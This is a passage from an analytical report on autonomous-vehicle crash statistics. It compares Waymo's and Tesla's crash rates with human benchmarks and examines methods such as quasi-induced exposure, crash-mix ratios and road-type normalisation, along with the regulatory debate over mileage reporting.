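| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

The rates are high because they count every crash in the federal files, however minor. Insurance claims against Waymo are less than a tenth as frequent as these crashes.

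Austin's rate is high largely because the estimate of its mileage was too low. Jang divided about 116 million miles among the cities by their shares of all Waymo's driverless miles up to December 2025. Austin's share was 6.3%, but Waymo started there late and grew quickly, so the city's share of recent miles was larger. Waymo's cumulative total for Austin was 0.6 million miles at the end of 2024, 10.7 million a year later and 15.8 million by March 2026. Even at a constant pace through 2025, the cars would have driven at least 10.6 million miles there between mid-June 2025 and the end of March 2026. That puts Austin's rate at 7.0 or less. The same calculation lowers the rate for Los Angeles from 7.2 to at most 5.9.

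For a city with no record, classic credibility weighting uses the plain average. Jang proposes giving more weight to the cities that most resemble the new one. The method divides each city into hexagons about 460 metres across and describes them by their roads, population, commuting habits, land use and past crashes. A neural network then learns to treat hexagons as similar when people crash in them about equally often. On a scale where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 for similarity with San Francisco, so a forecast for Boston relies mostly on San Francisco's data. Denver scores 0.76 with Austin and 0.74 with Phoenix.

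The idea is sensible, but the published forecasts are almost certainly too low. The median for Boston is 1.18 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 8.3, compared with a rate of 7.0 in San Francisco. Denver's median is 0.98 and Miami's is 0.68, far below the rate in any city where Waymo's cars had driven. The likely cause is the formula for new cities in the paper's appendix, which omits the effect of the software version. For the dominant version, that effect multiplies the crash rate by about six. Restoring it would give roughly 7 for Boston, 6 for Denver and 4 for Miami.

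Jang also tested the method by hiding one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that let crash rates differ between cities did far better than one that gave every city the same rate. But weighting cities by similarity did no better than treating them as unrelated draws from one population. In Jang's simulations, showing an advantage reliably took about 12 cities, even when the similarity scores were correct. Waymo operates in almost that many, but its hub gives mileage for only five.

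It is also unclear whether an analyst forecasting crashes in a new city should carry over the fleet's crash rate or the ratio of that rate to that of local human drivers. Atlanta allows a small test. Applying Waymo's injury crash rate in the four older cities up to December 2025 to Atlanta's 8.6 million miles gives a forecast of about six injury crashes. Applying the ratio to Atlanta's high human benchmark gives about ten. Waymo had seven, which is compatible with both. In a city where people crash much less often than in Atlanta, the ratio would give the lower forecast, so a cautious insurer would calculate both and use the higher.

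Expanding to freeways is a bigger change than expanding to another city, because speeds are higher and the usual crashes are different. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing touched the Waymo, the company's comparison with human drivers leaves this crash out.

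Waymo plans to report freeway data separately once it has driven enough miles on freeways. Until then, a freeway estimate can start from the street record but should give it little weight.

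## Comparing fleets that publish no mileage

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and Waymo is the only operator of driverless cars that publishes its mileage in useful detail. Teoh and colleagues note in the insurance institute's study that other companies release no mileage or very little. Of the 736 incidents in the study, 248 involved operators other than Waymo. The researchers judged 159 of the 736 serious enough for a police report, and they could not include the 70 of those that involved other operators in the comparison with human drivers.

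From crash records alone, analysts can either treat the vehicles that other drivers run into as a sample of the traffic or compare the mix of crash types. Both measure something narrower than a crash rate. Analysts can test both methods on Waymo's crash records and check the results against crash rates calculated from its mileage.

### What operators have to disclose

As of late 2026, federal rules still do not require operators to report mileage. When NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the Standing General Order for three years, IIHS (2026) replied in April that the agency should require every fleet to report monthly mileage by location. Teoh and colleagues add in their study that the mileage figures should separate driverless from supervised miles. In its letter, IIHS also asked for a standard crash-type code in every record, so that researchers would not have to work out the type from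 an operator's description.

NHTSA rejected the mileage request. Its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026) describes the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and argues that adding mileage would change the order's focus and the burden on companies. NHTSA can still ask a company for mileage during an investigation.

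The extra burden of reporting mileage looks small. NHTSA expects 67 companies a year to report crashes of automated vehicles, and it allows two hours for each crash report. If each monthly mileage table also took two hours, the companies would spend about 1,600 hours a year on them, which would add about 8% to the 19,208 hours that the agency expects the order to take. The objection about purpose is more serious, but even an early-warning system has to distinguish a rise in the crash rate from a rise in driving.

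The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, told NHTSA that the crash data are of limited use because they aren't adjusted for the number of vehicles or miles. The group was also complaining about the work of reporting, but its point supports the institute's request.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give researchers another chance to ask for mileage data. The administration is also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

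California went further on 28 April 2026, when it adopted rules that require companies to report vehicle miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some provisions take effect later. A company's duties depend on its permit type and on whether its vehicles need a driver, according to Inside Global Tech. The mileage will help outside researchers only if the state publishes it in enough detail, ideally by city and month, and it will not cover driving in other states.

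The same rules require a company with ordinary-sized cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it applies to run a commercial service. At the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. Completing 50,000 miles without a crash is therefore almost no evidence about a fleet's crash rate.

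### Struck vehicles as a stand-in for traffic

Quasi-induced exposure estimates how much a group of vehicles drives from how often other vehicles run into it. A driver who isn't paying attention hits whichever car happens to be in front, so if a fleet does 2% of a city's driving, its cars should make up about 2% of the cars that other drivers hit from behind.

Suppose a city has 1,000 two-vehicle rear-end crashes in a year. A fleet's cars are hit from behind in 20 of them and hit the vehicle ahead in 5. From the 20, an analyst would estimate that the fleet does 2% of the driving. If its cars ran into others as often per mile as everyone else's do, they would also hit the vehicle ahead in 2% of the crashes, or 20. They do so in 5, so the fleet's relative risk of running into another vehicle is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25.

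The comparison with human drivers doesn't require mileage either. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so where people drive nearly all the cars, the ratio of striking to struck human drivers is very close to 1. This holds on any road and at any hour, an advantage over crashes per mile. A fleet's cars will rear-end others more often on busy streets than on quiet ones, but others will also rear-end them more often, so the extra risk largely cancels out in the ratio.

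Jang applied the method to rear-end crashes involving driverless vehicles from 2021 to 2024, counting only those with a visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. The ratio of striking to struck vehicles was 0.121 for the automated vehicles (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23) and 1.000 for human drivers in a national sample of police-reported crashes. Other definitions of a reportable crash gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150.

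The result depends on knowing which vehicle hit the other. Jang also had a language model infer this from the operators' written descriptions, but its answers tended to follow the operators' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, and the model's answer matched in only 7. Jang therefore based the 0.121 on the points of contact.

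In principle the method works for every operator, but in those years it had few to work on. Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless incidents in Jang's data. Nearly all the rest must have been Cruise's, since Teoh and colleagues found that every incident listed with only a remote operator was Cruise's, and that company stopped driverless service in October 2023. (Waymo entered "none" for the operator. A researcher who keeps only those records gets 455 Waymo incidents and one other.)

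Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.45. Even the upper end is a good result for Cruise, but Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed almost four times as often per mile in San Francisco as Uber drivers did. Both findings can be right because the ratio covers only rear-end crashes, and it falls when other drivers hit a fleet's cars more often, which does not make the fleet safer.

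Newer federal data can inflate the ratio of crashes in which a fleet's cars hit another vehicle to those in which another vehicle hit them. Operators can now leave out minor crashes with damage of up to $1,000 if another vehicle hit theirs, but not if theirs hit the other vehicle. Suppose a fleet's cars hit others 10 times and others hit them 40 times, and the operator leaves out half of the 40 as minor. The federal files would show 10 and 20, and the ratio would double from 0.25 to 0.5. An analyst can avoid this by counting only crashes with an airbag deployment or a trip to hospital, which operators must report whichever vehicle hit the other.

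### Checking the method against Waymo's mileage

Quasi-induced exposure assumes that other drivers hit a fleet's cars as often per mile as they hit other cars. The insurance institute's data make it possible to check this assumption for Waymo. The table covers two-vehicle rear-end crashes.

| Role of the vehicle | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
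|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striking | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |

Without the mileage, an analyst would divide 2 by 13 and get 0.15. With it, Waymo's rate of running into other vehicles is 0.09 times the human rate. The general relationship is:

**Ratio of striking to struck = relative striking rate per mile ÷ relative struck rate per mile**

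Here the ratio is 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15. Other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile than they ran into one another, so the count of struck vehicles underestimates how far the fleet drove. The method therefore understates Waymo's reduction, giving 85% instead of the 91% calculated from mileage.

These results are based on only 15 crashes. One more striking crash would have raised the ratio from 0.15 to 0.23, and the 95% interval for the ratio of 2 to 13 runs from about 0.02 to 0.68. The interval for the struck rate just includes 1, so the difference may be due to chance and the assumption may hold.

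If the difference is real, the better figure depends on its cause. Waymo's cars may brake early and smoothly, giving the driver behind more time. In that case, the mileage estimated from struck vehicles is too low, and 0.09 is the better estimate. But the cars may also have driven on slower or quieter streets than the human drivers did, where rear-end crashes of every kind are rarer. Then the comparison per mile makes Waymo look safer than it is, and 0.15 is the better estimate because the method cancels out the effect of the roads. The crash counts aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

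Early test cars seem to have violated the assumption in the opposite direction. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017) analysed reports that five manufacturers filed between September 2014 and March 2017. In the most common crash, a conventional vehicle ran into the back of the automated one, and this was twice as frequent as rear-end "fender-benders" were for conventional cars. If other drivers hit a fleet's cars twice as often per mile as they hit conventional cars, and the fleet's cars hit others exactly as often as people do, the ratio is 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, and the fleet appears to run into others half as often as people do.

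Abrupt braking could cause that pattern, but Jang looked for signs of it and found none. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven vehicles. This is weak evidence against abrupt braking, because a car that brakes too hard may still be moving when the car behind hits it. The struck rate of 0.60 is better evidence that Waymo's cars did not have this problem, at least in crashes serious enough for a police report.

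The struck vehicle can also be at fault. Teoh and colleagues examined 53 rear-end crashes of automated vehicles from all companies, with and without safety drivers. They recorded that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 3 crashes, but judged it the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in 7. Sorting the crashes by main contributor instead of by striking vehicle would raise the ratio from 3 ÷ 50 = 0.06 to 7 ÷ 46 = 0.15.

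### Comparing the mix of crashes

A crash-mix comparison takes the share of a fleet's crashes that are of one type and divides it by the same share for human drivers. It shows which types are unusually common or rare among the fleet's crashes, but not how often the fleet has them. For that, the analyst needs the overall rate ratio:

**Rate ratio for one type = ratio of shares × overall rate ratio**

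In the insurance institute's data, 4 of Waymo's 64 crashes (6.3%) involved only one vehicle, compared with 119,707 of 900,509 (13.3%) for human drivers. Multiplying the ratio of these shares, 0.47, by the overall rate ratio, 0.32, gives a single-vehicle rate ratio of 0.15, the same figure that Teoh and colleagues obtained directly from mileage. The results agree because both calculations use the same crashes and miles. For other crash types, the shares alone can be misleading.

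| Crash type | Share of Waymo's crashes | Share of human drivers' crashes | Ratio of shares | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 6.3% | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Rear-end, striking | 3.1% | 10.7% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Rear-end, struck | 20.3% | 10.7% | 1.90 | 0.60 |
| T-bone or angle | 35.9% | 29.1% | 1.24 | 0.39 |
| Involving a cyclist | 4.7% | 1.2% | 3.77 | 1.19 |

Rear-end crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo make up almost twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' crashes, but they are 40% less common per mile. Crashes with cyclists make up nearly four times the human share, but they are only 19% more common per mile. That estimate is based on three crashes, and the 95% interval for the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate runs from 0.38 to 3.69.

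Shares have to add up to 100%, so a fleet that gets better at avoiding one type of crash will seem to get worse at avoiding the others. Single-vehicle crashes make up 13 of every 100 crashes in the human mix. If a system prevented all of them and changed nothing else, the share of each remaining type would rise by about 15%.

Even when a fleet's overall crash rate is unknown, the formula can show how high that rate could be before the fleet had as many crashes of a given type per mile as human drivers. The limit is the overall human crash rate divided by the ratio of shares. If the ratio of shares for single-vehicle crashes is 0.47, the fleet has fewer of them per mile than human drivers as long as its overall crash rate is less than about 2.1 times theirs.

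Jang compared the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles with the mix in the national sample of police-reported crashes, under several definitions of a reportable crash. Jang also tried reweighting the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which the fleets operate. Only two differences held in every version. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

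By the limit above, a fleet could have as many turn-across-path crashes per mile as human drivers only if its overall crash rate were at least 2.2 times theirs. For single-vehicle crashes, its overall rate would have to be at least 1.8 times theirs. Waymo's overall rate is far below both thresholds, but readers can't rule out rates that high for a company that publishes no mileage.

The single-vehicle result is the more reliable of the two. A language model assigned the crash types, and its labels matched the fields in the federal records only 74% of the time across all types. But it found every single-vehicle crash that the records identified, and its only error for that type was to include some crashes that didn't belong. Correcting for this lowers the range to between 0.16 and 0.48.

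Jang could not confirm from the federal records which crashes were turns across another vehicle's path, so Jang calculated an upper limit that does not depend on the model by counting every collision between motor vehicles in which either was turning left or making a U-turn. The ratio was 0.57 to 0.76 in the comparisons with the unweighted human data and 1.24 after reweighting. The true figure is probably well below such a generous limit, but the finding depends on the model's reading of the descriptions.

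Jang's ratio for single-vehicle crashes was 0.16 to 0.42 in the records that are almost purely Waymo's. Multiplying by the overall rate ratio of 0.32 gives 0.05 to 0.13, which is below the 0.15 calculated from mileage. The institute counts a crash between one vehicle and a pedestrian or cyclist as a single-vehicle crash, while Jang puts those crashes in a separate group. The two studies also use different human data, one from the whole country and the other from Waymo's cities.

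### Odds at dawn and in turns

A larger comparison of crash records had a main result less favourable to automated vehicles. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) compared 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. Under most conditions, vehicles with automated driving systems had lower odds of a crash, for example 0.34 times the human odds in rain. But their odds were 5.25 times the human odds at dawn and dusk, and 1.98 times in turns.

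The 5.25 is the odds that a vehicle in a dawn or dusk crash was automated, divided by the same odds for crashes in other light. It is not a ratio of crash risks, because every vehicle in both groups had crashed and the data don't show how much each group drove at dawn or dusk. In medicine, a case-control study compares people who have a disease with similar people who don't, and the healthy group shows how common a suspected cause is in ordinary life. These crash data have no such comparison group.

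A hypothetical fleet shows how much such odds can differ from the risk per mile. Its cars crash half as often per mile as human drivers in every kind of light, but they do 20% of their driving at dawn and dusk, compared with 5% for people. Miles are in millions.

| Light | Human miles | Human crashes | Fleet miles | Fleet crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn and dusk | 5 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Other times | 95 | 380 | 80 | 160 |

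The odds ratio is (40 ÷ 160) ÷ (20 ÷ 380) = 4.75, even though the fleet has half the human crash rate at dusk. A high ratio can also result from good driving at other times. If a fleet matched the human crash rate at dusk and had a fifth of it at other times, with the same mix of miles, the ratio would be 5. Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles' accidents "occur more frequently" than human ones at dawn and dusk, but that conclusion requires mileage data.

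The raw counts don't show the excess either. Dawn and dusk account for 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes and 4.9% of the human-driven ones. The 3.5% is about 74 of 2,100 crashes and pools two levels of automation. Even if all 74 involved vehicles with automated driving systems, their unadjusted odds ratio would be only about 1.4. The rest of the 5.25 comes from how the statistical model matches crashes and adjusts for other conditions. Matching can uncover a real difference that raw counts hide, but a result that depends this much on the model needs confirmation from other data. The paper suggests that shadows and reflections from a low sun may confuse the sensors, which is possible, but the crash records don't test this.

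Pooling levels of automation can create false patterns. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,099 involved vehicles with automated driving systems and 1,001 involved vehicles with driver assistance, which people use mainly on highways. Rain was falling in 11% of the pooled crashes but 5% of the crashes of human-driven cars, which makes automation look worse in rain. The paper reports that the share in rain was 13.65% higher for driver assistance than for automated driving systems. If that means percentage points, the shares were about 18% and 4.5%, and the excess came entirely from vehicles with driver assistance, which a person supervises.

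The finding on turns seems to contradict Jang's because the two analyses measured different things. Jang counted only crashes during driverless operation in which either vehicle turned across the other's path. Abdel-Aty and Ding looked at what the vehicle was doing before the crash and counted turns of every kind. A robotaxi could have few collisions with oncoming traffic but many sideswipes in right turns. It probably also makes more turns per mile than the average car, because it stays in the city and circles blocks to reach passengers. Jang considers the results not directly comparable and doesn't try to reconcile them.

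Abdel-Aty and Ding counted 252 rear-end crashes in which a human-driven vehicle hit a vehicle with an automated driving system, and 67 in which a vehicle with such a system hit a human-driven one. For the vehicles with automated systems, the ratio of striking to struck is 67 ÷ 252 = 0.27. But a person was driving the automated vehicle in 72% of the 67 crashes and in 36% of the 252. Excluding those crashes lowers the ratio to about 0.12.

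| Who was driving the automated car | Striking | Struck | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 19 | 161 | 0.12 |
| A person | 48 | 91 | 0.53 |
| Either | 67 | 252 | 0.27 |

The software's ratio of 0.12 almost exactly matches Jang's, but the two studies share some federal crash reports, so this is not independent confirmation. The older data also include many minor crashes and cars with safety drivers. Some of the 48 crashes under manual control may be attributable to the software, if a safety driver took over too late to avoid the car in front. Attributing half of them to the software would raise its ratio to 43 ÷ 161 = 0.27.

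## Reconstructing the mix of miles from partial data: Tesla's figures

Tesla discloses more than operators that publish no mileage, but much less than Waymo. It publishes miles per crash for its driver-assistance systems and occasional totals for its robotaxis, but reveals little about where or when the cars drove, so an analyst has to reconstruct the mix of miles from other sources.

The driver-assistance figures cover two Level 2 systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed, mainly on freeways, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets. A human driver supervises both systems, so the figures can't show how often the software would crash without supervision.

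### Miles per crash

Tesla began publishing quarterly safety reports in 2018. Teslarati's *Tesla publishes its Q3 2024 vehicle safety report* gives a typical set of figures, converted here to crashes per million miles.

| Third quarter of 2024 | Miles per crash | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with Autopilot on | 7.08 million | 0.14 |
| Teslas with Autopilot off | 1.29 million | 0.78 |
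| US average | about 670,000 | 1.49 |

Tesla's figures show Teslas on Autopilot crashing about a tenth as often as the average American car, but that gap is not a usable estimate because the two rates count crashes differently. Tesla counts a crash of its own cars only if an airbag or other active restraint deploys, which it says happens in nearly any crash at about 12 mph or above. The US figure uses a different threshold, and this mismatch makes Tesla look safer by comparison. The US figure also seems to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles, since US police record one crashed vehicle about every 300,000 miles. That mismatch makes the average driver look safer.

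Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids both problems, because Tesla counts the same kinds of events in both cases. The main remaining differences are the roads and the drivers.

### Goodall's normalisation

*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) estimates how much of Autopilot's advantage comes from freeway driving. Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021 gave crash rates but no breakdown by road type, so Goodall took the breakdown from other sources.

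The road shares came from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. The cars drove 323,384 miles, many of them around Boston. Drivers did 93% of their Autopilot miles on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, but only 30% of their manual miles. Goodall treated these roads as freeways.

The relative risk came from the large in-car camera study that Goodall had also used to estimate a sober driver's crash rate. Its drivers had 3.86 severe or police-reportable crashes per million miles on freeways and 7.76 on other roads, a ratio of 2.01. Goodall carried over only this ratio, not the rates.

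These numbers are enough to split Tesla's overall crash rate into freeway and non-freeway rates. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's rate was 0.239 crashes per million miles. If *r* is its rate on freeways, its rate on other roads is 2.01*r*, and 0.93*r* + 0.07 × 2.01*r* = 0.239. That gives 0.223 on freeways and 0.449 elsewhere. The camera study's drivers drove 28% of their miles on freeways. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would be 0.28 × 0.223 + 0.72 × 0.449 = 0.386.

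The same steps only slightly raise the rate for manual driving with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, from 0.488 to 0.495. In that quarter, Autopilot's advantage shrank from 51% to 22%. The table averages all 11 quarters.

| Crashes per million miles | Autopilot | Manual, with active safety features | Autopilot's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Tesla reported | 0.28 | 0.49 | 43% |
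| Adjusted for road type | 0.45 | 0.49 | 10% |
| Adjusted for road type and age | about 0.49 | about 0.55 | 10% |

In two of the quarters, both in 2019, the adjusted rate was 7% to 9% higher with Autopilot than without it.

The age adjustment uses a survey of 424 Tesla owners. Of these, 13% were under 40, compared with 38% of licensed drivers, and nearly half were between 55 and 74. Weighting the camera study's crash rates by the owners' ages gives 6.2 crashes per million miles, and weighting them by the ages of all licensed drivers gives 6.9. Goodall therefore raised Tesla's rates by 11%. The correction affects how Teslas compare with the general public but not Autopilot's advantage over manual driving, because Goodall applied it to both. It doesn't account for any difference in how much older and younger owners use Autopilot.

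The 10% is sensitive to the 2.01. If *k* is the crash rate on other roads divided by the rate on freeways, Goodall's method reduces to:

**Adjusted ratio = reported ratio × (0.30 + 0.70k) ÷ (0.93 + 0.07k)**

The camera study contains several possible values of *k*, depending on which crashes an analyst counts.

| Crashes counted | k | Autopilot's adjusted rate compared with manual driving |
|---|---|---|
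| Airbag deployments | 0.90 | 47% lower |
| Severe, including airbag deployments | 1.83 | 15% lower |
| Severe or police-reportable (Goodall's choice) | 2.01 | 10% lower |
| All, including minor | 3.38 | 29% higher |

Airbag deployments seem closest to Tesla's definition, but the study recorded only about nine, far too few to compare crash rates on different roads. Goodall's category is probably too broad, since the study's drivers had 6.7 such crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.5 crashes for Tesla's manual drivers. With the ratios of 1.7 to 2.8 that Waymo's researchers found for injury crashes, Autopilot's crash rate would be between 20% lower and 14% higher than the manual rate.

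Drivers also often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are riskier than staying in a lane. Tesla assigns a crash to Autopilot if the system was on within the previous five seconds, but that doesn't correct for Autopilot's miles being easier. Some of the remaining 10% may therefore be due to when people choose to use Autopilot.

A shift in road mix can also look like a change in safety. Autopilot's figure fell to 6.36 million miles per crash in the third quarter of 2025, according to EVMagz, or 11% more crashes per mile than a year earlier. InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* noted that this was the third straight quarter of decline. By Goodall's method, the whole increase could come from drivers doing 19% of their Autopilot miles off freeways instead of 7%, with no change in the software. Tesla's quarterly totals don't show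 whether that happened.

### The revised rates

In January 2023, Tesla replaced its past figures. It merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot (with and without active safety features) and said it had found double-counted crashes, events in which no restraint had deployed, and faulty mileage records. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) compares the old figures with the new ones. Goodall discloses in the note having been a paid expert witness for people suing Tesla.

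Autopilot's crash rates are an average of 3.6% lower in the new figures than in the old ones, although single quarters moved by up to 13% in either direction. The rates without Autopilot changed far more. Over the 11 quarters with both old and new figures, the old averages for driving without Autopilot were 0.49 crashes per million miles with active safety features and 0.70 without them. The new average, which combines these two groups, is 0.71.

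A combined rate should lie between the two rates that make it up, but in eight of the 11 quarters it was higher than both. In the other three, even the most balanced mix of miles that fits the combined rate has Teslas driving 6.3 times as far without active safety features as with them. That is very unlikely, because automatic emergency braking turns on by default each time the car starts, and a survey of cars of various makes at service departments found 93% of front crash prevention systems switched on.

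Goodall could not tell whether Tesla had classified the safety features in an unusual way or left some driving out of the new figures. The revision increases Autopilot's unadjusted advantage for the same quarters from 43% to 62%. After Goodall's road adjustment, the advantage is 40% instead of 10%.

### What the newer figures answer

In late 2025, Tesla began publishing a separate report on FSD. According to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*, drivers using FSD travelled about 2.9 million miles per major collision, compared with 505,000 for all US drivers. A major collision is one that fires an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. For minor collisions, the figures were 986,000 and 178,000 miles. FSD's collision rate was more than 80% lower in both comparisons.

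The report also separates highway from non-highway driving, so an analyst can compare FSD with manually driven Teslas on each kind of road. This removes the need for Goodall's main adjustment, which used each road type's share of miles from 28 cars in another study. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup". It is better than a comparison with the national average, but it doesn't account for when drivers choose to switch FSD on, or for crashes they prevent by taking over.

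The split also helps in judging trends. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a blog critical of Tesla, notes that non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 one. If FSD crashes twice as often per mile off highways, that shift alone would raise its overall crash rate by about 4%.

The US averages by road type are much weaker. Federal data didn't offer a comparable split, so Tesla used the split from its own manually driven cars. If those cars crash on highways at half their overall rate, Tesla sets the US highway rate at half the US overall rate. This method makes the ratio between the average American car's crash rate and a manually driven Tesla's the same on every road type. Tesla estimated the US rate of minor collisions in the same way.

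The overall US average also has a problem of definition. Tesla divided national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. It argues that these crashes are the closest match in severity, since most police-reported crashes only damage property. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object, in a letter released by Markey's office (2026), that airbags did not deploy in many towed cars and that Tesla could have used federal data on airbags.

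The difference may be large. Tesla's US average works out to 1.98 vehicles per million miles, while Waymo's human benchmark for an airbag deployment in the driver's own vehicle is 1.06 on city streets in Waymo's areas. FSD's rate would be about 67% lower than Waymo's benchmark, compared with 83% lower than Tesla's average. This is only a rough check, because the places differ and Tesla also counts restraints other than airbags.

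The senators also object that the average American car is much older than the average Tesla, and that a crash that destroys a car's communications may never reach Tesla's records. They contrast Tesla's five-second rule with the 30 seconds in the federal reporting order. Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions could skew the US average in either direction, but maintains that the comparison with manually driven Teslas clearly shows FSD's benefit.

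### Robotaxi crashes and the miles behind them

Tesla's robotaxis are a separate case because the company reports their crashes as those of an automated driving system. The service began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could stop it. Tesla started removing these safety monitors in January 2026.

The early crash rates depended on mileage that outsiders had to estimate. Tesla told investors that autumn that the fleet had driven about 250,000 miles, and TechSpot compared that figure with four crashes. For the period to November 2025, Electrek counted nine crashes and estimated about 500,000 miles from a chart in Tesla's results. An article quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026) estimated roughly 700,000 miles for the same period and extended the total to 800,000 by mid-January, when the crash count had reached 14.

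Tesla has announced mileage totals for its driverless cars. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported the July figure, and *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported the September one. Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and counts 24 driverless crashes in the federal files.

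| Period | Safety monitor | Crashes | Miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To autumn 2025 | Yes | 4 | 250,000 | 16 |
| To November 2025 | Yes | 9 | 500,000 to 700,000 | 13 to 18 |
| To mid-January 2026 | Yes | 14 | about 800,000 | 17.5 |
| To September 2026 | No | 24 | nearly 2 million | about 12 |

The 800,000 figure could be too low or too high. It counts only paid miles, which leaves out driving between passengers. If those miles added 50% to the total, the rate would fall from 17.5 to 11.7. But the figure may also include miles from outside Austin, because the chart in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) doesn't break paid miles down by city, and Tesla's robotaxi service also covers the San Francisco Bay Area, where human drivers use supervised FSD. If a quarter of the 800,000 miles came from there, the rate for the Austin fleet would rise to 23.

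Motorhead describes a surge in driverless crashes, from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage grew faster. The fleet had about 18 crashes in its first million miles, which it completed around the start of September, and six in roughly the next million. The crash rate seems to have fallen by about two-thirds, although late reports could still add to September's count.

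Tesla's claim of 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" is also weak evidence. "Notable" has no standard meaning. Even if it meant a police-reportable crash, human drivers at the insurance institute's average rate of 4.06 such crashes per million miles would have about 1.5 crashes over that distance, and a one-in-five chance of having none.

### Monitors and remote drivers

Removing monitors should raise the crash rate if nothing else changes. Tesla's rate was lower without them, but the software was also newer, the service had spread to other cities in Texas and Florida, and its hours had changed. Tesla once stopped driverless Cybercab rides in Austin at 11 p.m. but now runs robotaxis around the clock (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*).

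Motorhead counts 43 robotaxi crashes, 19 of them with monitors, so dividing all 43 by the 2 million driverless miles would give 21.5 per million, almost double the driverless rate. Supervised and driverless crashes also need to be separated for the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, because humans were supervising in four of its eight reported crashes.

In three crashes since January, a remote employee was driving the robotaxi. Leaving these crashes out lowers the driverless rate from 12 to 10.5 crashes per million miles. Excluding them is reasonable for judging the software's driving, but a city should count them because people on the street face the risk from the whole service. In most of Tesla's remote-driving crashes, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the employee took over.

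### Contacts and police-reported crashes

Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis crashed four times as often as human drivers, and EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) put the ratio at up to eight. Both used the same 14 crashes and 800,000 miles, but they compared them with different crash rates for human drivers.

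| Human benchmark | Rate per million miles | Ratio with monitors (17.5) | Ratio without monitors (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One police-reported crash per 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Police-reported crashed vehicles, US surface streets | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Crashed vehicles with any damage, US estimate | about 9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

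The first benchmark counts crashes instead of vehicles and includes freeways. TechSpot also gives a version that allows for unreported crashes, one per 200,000 miles, but it too counts crashes instead of vehicles.

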